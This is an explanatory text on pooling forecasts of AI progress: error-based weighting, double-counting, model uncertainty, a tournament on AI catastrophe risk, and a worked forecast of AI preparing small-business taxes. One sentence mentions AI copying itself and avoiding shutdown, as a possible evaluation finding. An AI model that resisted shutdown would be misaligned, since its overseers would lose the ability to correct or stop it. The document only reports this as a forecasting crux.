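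In practice, the evidence overlaps, because modellers and managers read much of the same news. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that extremizing a pooled forecast slightly, by moving it away from 50%, is more likely to improve it than to harm it. But extremizing would have made the 2022 tournament's low forecasts of AI test scores even worse, because it enlarges the error when the whole group has missed something.

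### Weighting by past errors

Forecasters who have made many predictions of the same kind can use their errors to set the weights. Suppose two sources predict when AI will reach various benchmark scores. Their errors average out to zero, with standard deviations σ₁ for the better source and σ₂ for the weaker one, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The weight on the weaker source that makes the combined error smallest is

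(σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

With standard deviations of one year and two years, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Weight on the weaker source | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.89 years |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.97 years |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1 year |

At a correlation of 0.5, the weaker source effectively makes the same errors as the better one and adds unrelated errors of its own, so including it gains nothing. Above 0.5, its weight should in theory be negative, but few forecasters have enough data to rely on a negative weight, so a weight of zero is safer.

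A less accurate source can still improve a forecast if its errors differ from those of the other sources. If a forecaster already has one team of modellers, adding a group of shop managers may improve the forecast more than adding a second team of modellers, even if the managers predict AI progress less accurately than the second team.

The formula assumes that neither source is consistently early or late. Most groups have predicted that AI progress would come later than it did, so a forecaster should correct for that before calculating weights. There are no errors to measure for AGI itself, so fairly equal weights for generalists and specialists are a reasonable default. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate across all subjects, although specialists did better on AI.

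### Counting the same doubt twice

Technical forecasts often already contain everyday judgement. The AI Futures Project, for example, based its model's threshold for an automated coder partly on impressions of what AI could do. Anyone who averages the model's date with their own impression may be counting the same doubts or enthusiasm twice.

Suppose a forecaster believes that real jobs are much harder than test tasks. She can express this belief in either of two places:

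| Where she puts the doubt | Trend | Transfer | Other requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A low threshold and a low chance of transfer | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 22% |
| A high threshold and a higher chance of transfer | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 22% |
| Both places | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 13% |

In the second row, AI is less likely to reach the threshold in time, but a system that does reach it is more likely to cope with the job. The third row counts the difficulty of real jobs twice, because it uses the stricter threshold and then treats the system as if it had passed only the easier one. If the forecaster then averaged that 13% with the 10% of a manager who was also doubtful because real jobs are harder than tests, she would be counting the same doubt a third time.

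To avoid counting the same reason twice, a forecaster should write each reason next to the one number it affects. When she thinks of a new reason, she should check whether it is already on the list in different words.

### When the technical model may have the wrong structure

A technical model usually comes with a range that reflects noise in its data but not the possibility that the equation is wrong. A forecaster should widen the range when several equations fit the data about equally well but give different answers, or when the forecast lies far outside the data. Forecasts of AGI from time horizons have both problems.

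She can treat the competing equations as separate forecasts and pool them linearly. *Forecast combinations* (2022) gives the general method, in which the variance (the square of the standard deviation) has two parts:

variance of the pool = average variance of the forecasts + variance between their central dates

Suppose one model puts a milestone in 2032, with a standard deviation of two years, and another puts it in 2044, with a standard deviation of six. With equal weights, the average date is 2038 and the variance is

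(4 + 36) ÷ 2 + 36 = 56

so the standard deviation is 7.5 years. Most of the uncertainty comes from the disagreement between the models, which neither model's own range includes.

The error formula would be unsuitable here because it treats the models as two noisy measurements of the same date. With uncorrelated errors, it would give about 2033 with a standard deviation of 1.9 years. If only one of the models can have the right structure, combining them shouldn't make the forecaster more certain than either model would alone.

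Allowing for a wrong model doesn't always mean moving towards 50%. Suppose a model gives 90%, the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that its structure is wrong, and without it she would say 30%. Her forecast becomes

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability can hide this kind of ignorance. It describes a die with a star on at least one side and at most four. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6, and CSET would report both limits. A forecaster who can't choose between a 20% and a 60% chance of transfer can likewise report 11% to 34%. Forecasting tournaments require one number, but a hospital deciding how many nurses to train may learn more from the range.

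### Can discussion settle the disagreement?

People could talk until they agree instead of pooling their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, as reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 people who were very worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and 11 who were sceptical. All the concerned participants were specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

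Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical participants | 0.10% | 0.12% |

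Some of the small movement had a cause other than persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

Sceptics and concerned participants made similar forecasts of AI progress this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed mainly over what would happen next. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many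 steps.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow a typical pair's gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities seemed to be weak cruxes, although people argue about them constantly.

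The institute had few participants and chose them because they disagreed strongly, so less committed people might have changed their views more. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from the larger 2022 tournament, where four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views.

Scientists who work with their opponents seem to change their minds more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of them had run new studies together, which gave them evidence as well as arguments, whereas no study run in 2023 could show what AI will do by 2100.

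If discussion can't close a gap this wide, the combined forecast depends heavily on the pooling rule. Averaging the two groups' final medians of 20% and 0.12% as probabilities gives 10%, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%. A government official who read only one of these numbers would get a very misleading impression of what the participants thought, so it would be better to report both groups' forecasts and their reasons.

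### A worked forecast: taxes for small businesses

The following example turns a claim like Patel's, that AI will soon handle a small business's taxes, into a testable question. All the inputs are illustrative except METR's measurements.

By 31 December 2029, will researchers with no financial interest in the result publish a study in which one AI system prepares a year's tax returns for at least 100 small American businesses from their raw records, and makes serious errors no more often than professionals do on similar returns? An error is serious if it changes the tax owed by more than 5%. The owners may answer the system's questions and sign the returns, but nobody else may help.

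A forecaster working at the end of 2026 asks several bookkeepers how long the job takes. They say about 20 hours, including tracking down missing receipts. METR's horizons come mostly from software tasks, which have clearer instructions than bookkeeping, so she sets her threshold at a software horizon ten times as long, or 200 hours at an 80% success rate.

**The trend.** METR's result of 8 May 2026 was 3.1 hours. Reaching 200 hours takes

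log₂(200 ÷ 3.1) = 6 doublings

The system must exist by January 2029, 32 months after METR's result, to leave time for the study and to prepare the 2028 returns in spring 2029. To reach 200 hours by then, the horizon must double every 5.3 months or faster. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 200 hours in May 2028, and if it doubled every seven, in November 2029.

She doesn't know which trend will hold, so she considers three possibilities:

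| Trend from 2026 | Chance | Chance of 200 hours in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles about every 4 months | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Doubles about every 7 months | 35% | 20% | 7% |
| Stalls | 15% | 0% | 0% |

The total is 52%. It already allows for the chance that the trend line has the wrong shape, so she won't widen the final answer again for that reason.

Suppose a system with a 200-hour horizon exists. The forecaster must still estimate whether its ability would transfer to the job. The bookkeepers say the sums are easy and the hard part is getting a straight answer from an owner who has mixed family and business spending. She also knows that developers can check a completed tax form automatically but can't easily score a tactful phone call. She puts the chance of transfer at 50%, and would have gone lower if the tenfold threshold didn't already allow for messier work.

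**Publication.** If a system can do the job, researchers still have to find 100 willing businesses, get access to their records and publish in time. She gives this a 50% chance. The main route therefore has a probability of

0.52 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 13%

A system without a 200-hour horizon might also be able to do tax work, if that work turns out to consist of many short tasks. She gives this a 15% chance if the trend falls short, with the same 50% chance of publication. That adds 3.6 percentage points (0.48 × 0.15 × 0.5), for a total of about 17%.

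**Pooling.** She also asks a group of practised forecasters, who have seen only the wording of the question. They say 8%, mostly because questions with so many conditions rarely resolve as yes. Their estimate gives her partly new information, since she had thought much more about AI than about how often researchers finish such studies on time. She averages the log-odds, giving her own calculation twice the weight of theirs, and gets a final forecast of 13%. Averaging the probabilities would have given 14%, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

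Before publishing, the forecaster writes down what she expects to learn and how it would change her forecast. Each row of the table changes only one input. The last column shows her own calculation, before pooling.

| Observation | Chance of seeing it | Input now | Input if she sees it | Input if she doesn't | New result, if seen or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% horizon passes 15 hours by May 2027 | 50% | Trend, 52% | 80% | 24% | 22% or 12% |
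| AI completes the taxes of a few real businesses unaided by the end of 2027 | 40% | Transfer, 50% | 80% | 30% | 24% or 11% |
| Researchers announce a suitable study by June 2028 | 30% | Publication, 50% | 85% | 35% | 28% or 12% |

The horizon would reach 15 hours in May 2027 if it doubled every 5.3 months. METR has been changing its test tasks, so the forecaster should use a later result only if METR also reports earlier models' results on the same tasks.

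The revised inputs must average out to the current ones. In the second row,

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%

If they averaged 60%, she should raise her estimate now. Writing down both answers also makes it harder for her to decide later that she had expected whatever happened.

The two-to-one weighting needs its own test. She and the practised forecasters could each predict 20 smaller events due in 2027, such as whether a tax-software company will let AI contact clients directly. If their Brier score is clearly better than hers, she could reverse the weights, which would lower today's forecast from 13% to 10%. Twenty questions are few, so a narrow win for either side shouldn't change the weights much. Whenever she revises her own number, she should ask the other forecasters again, because their 8% will be out of date too.
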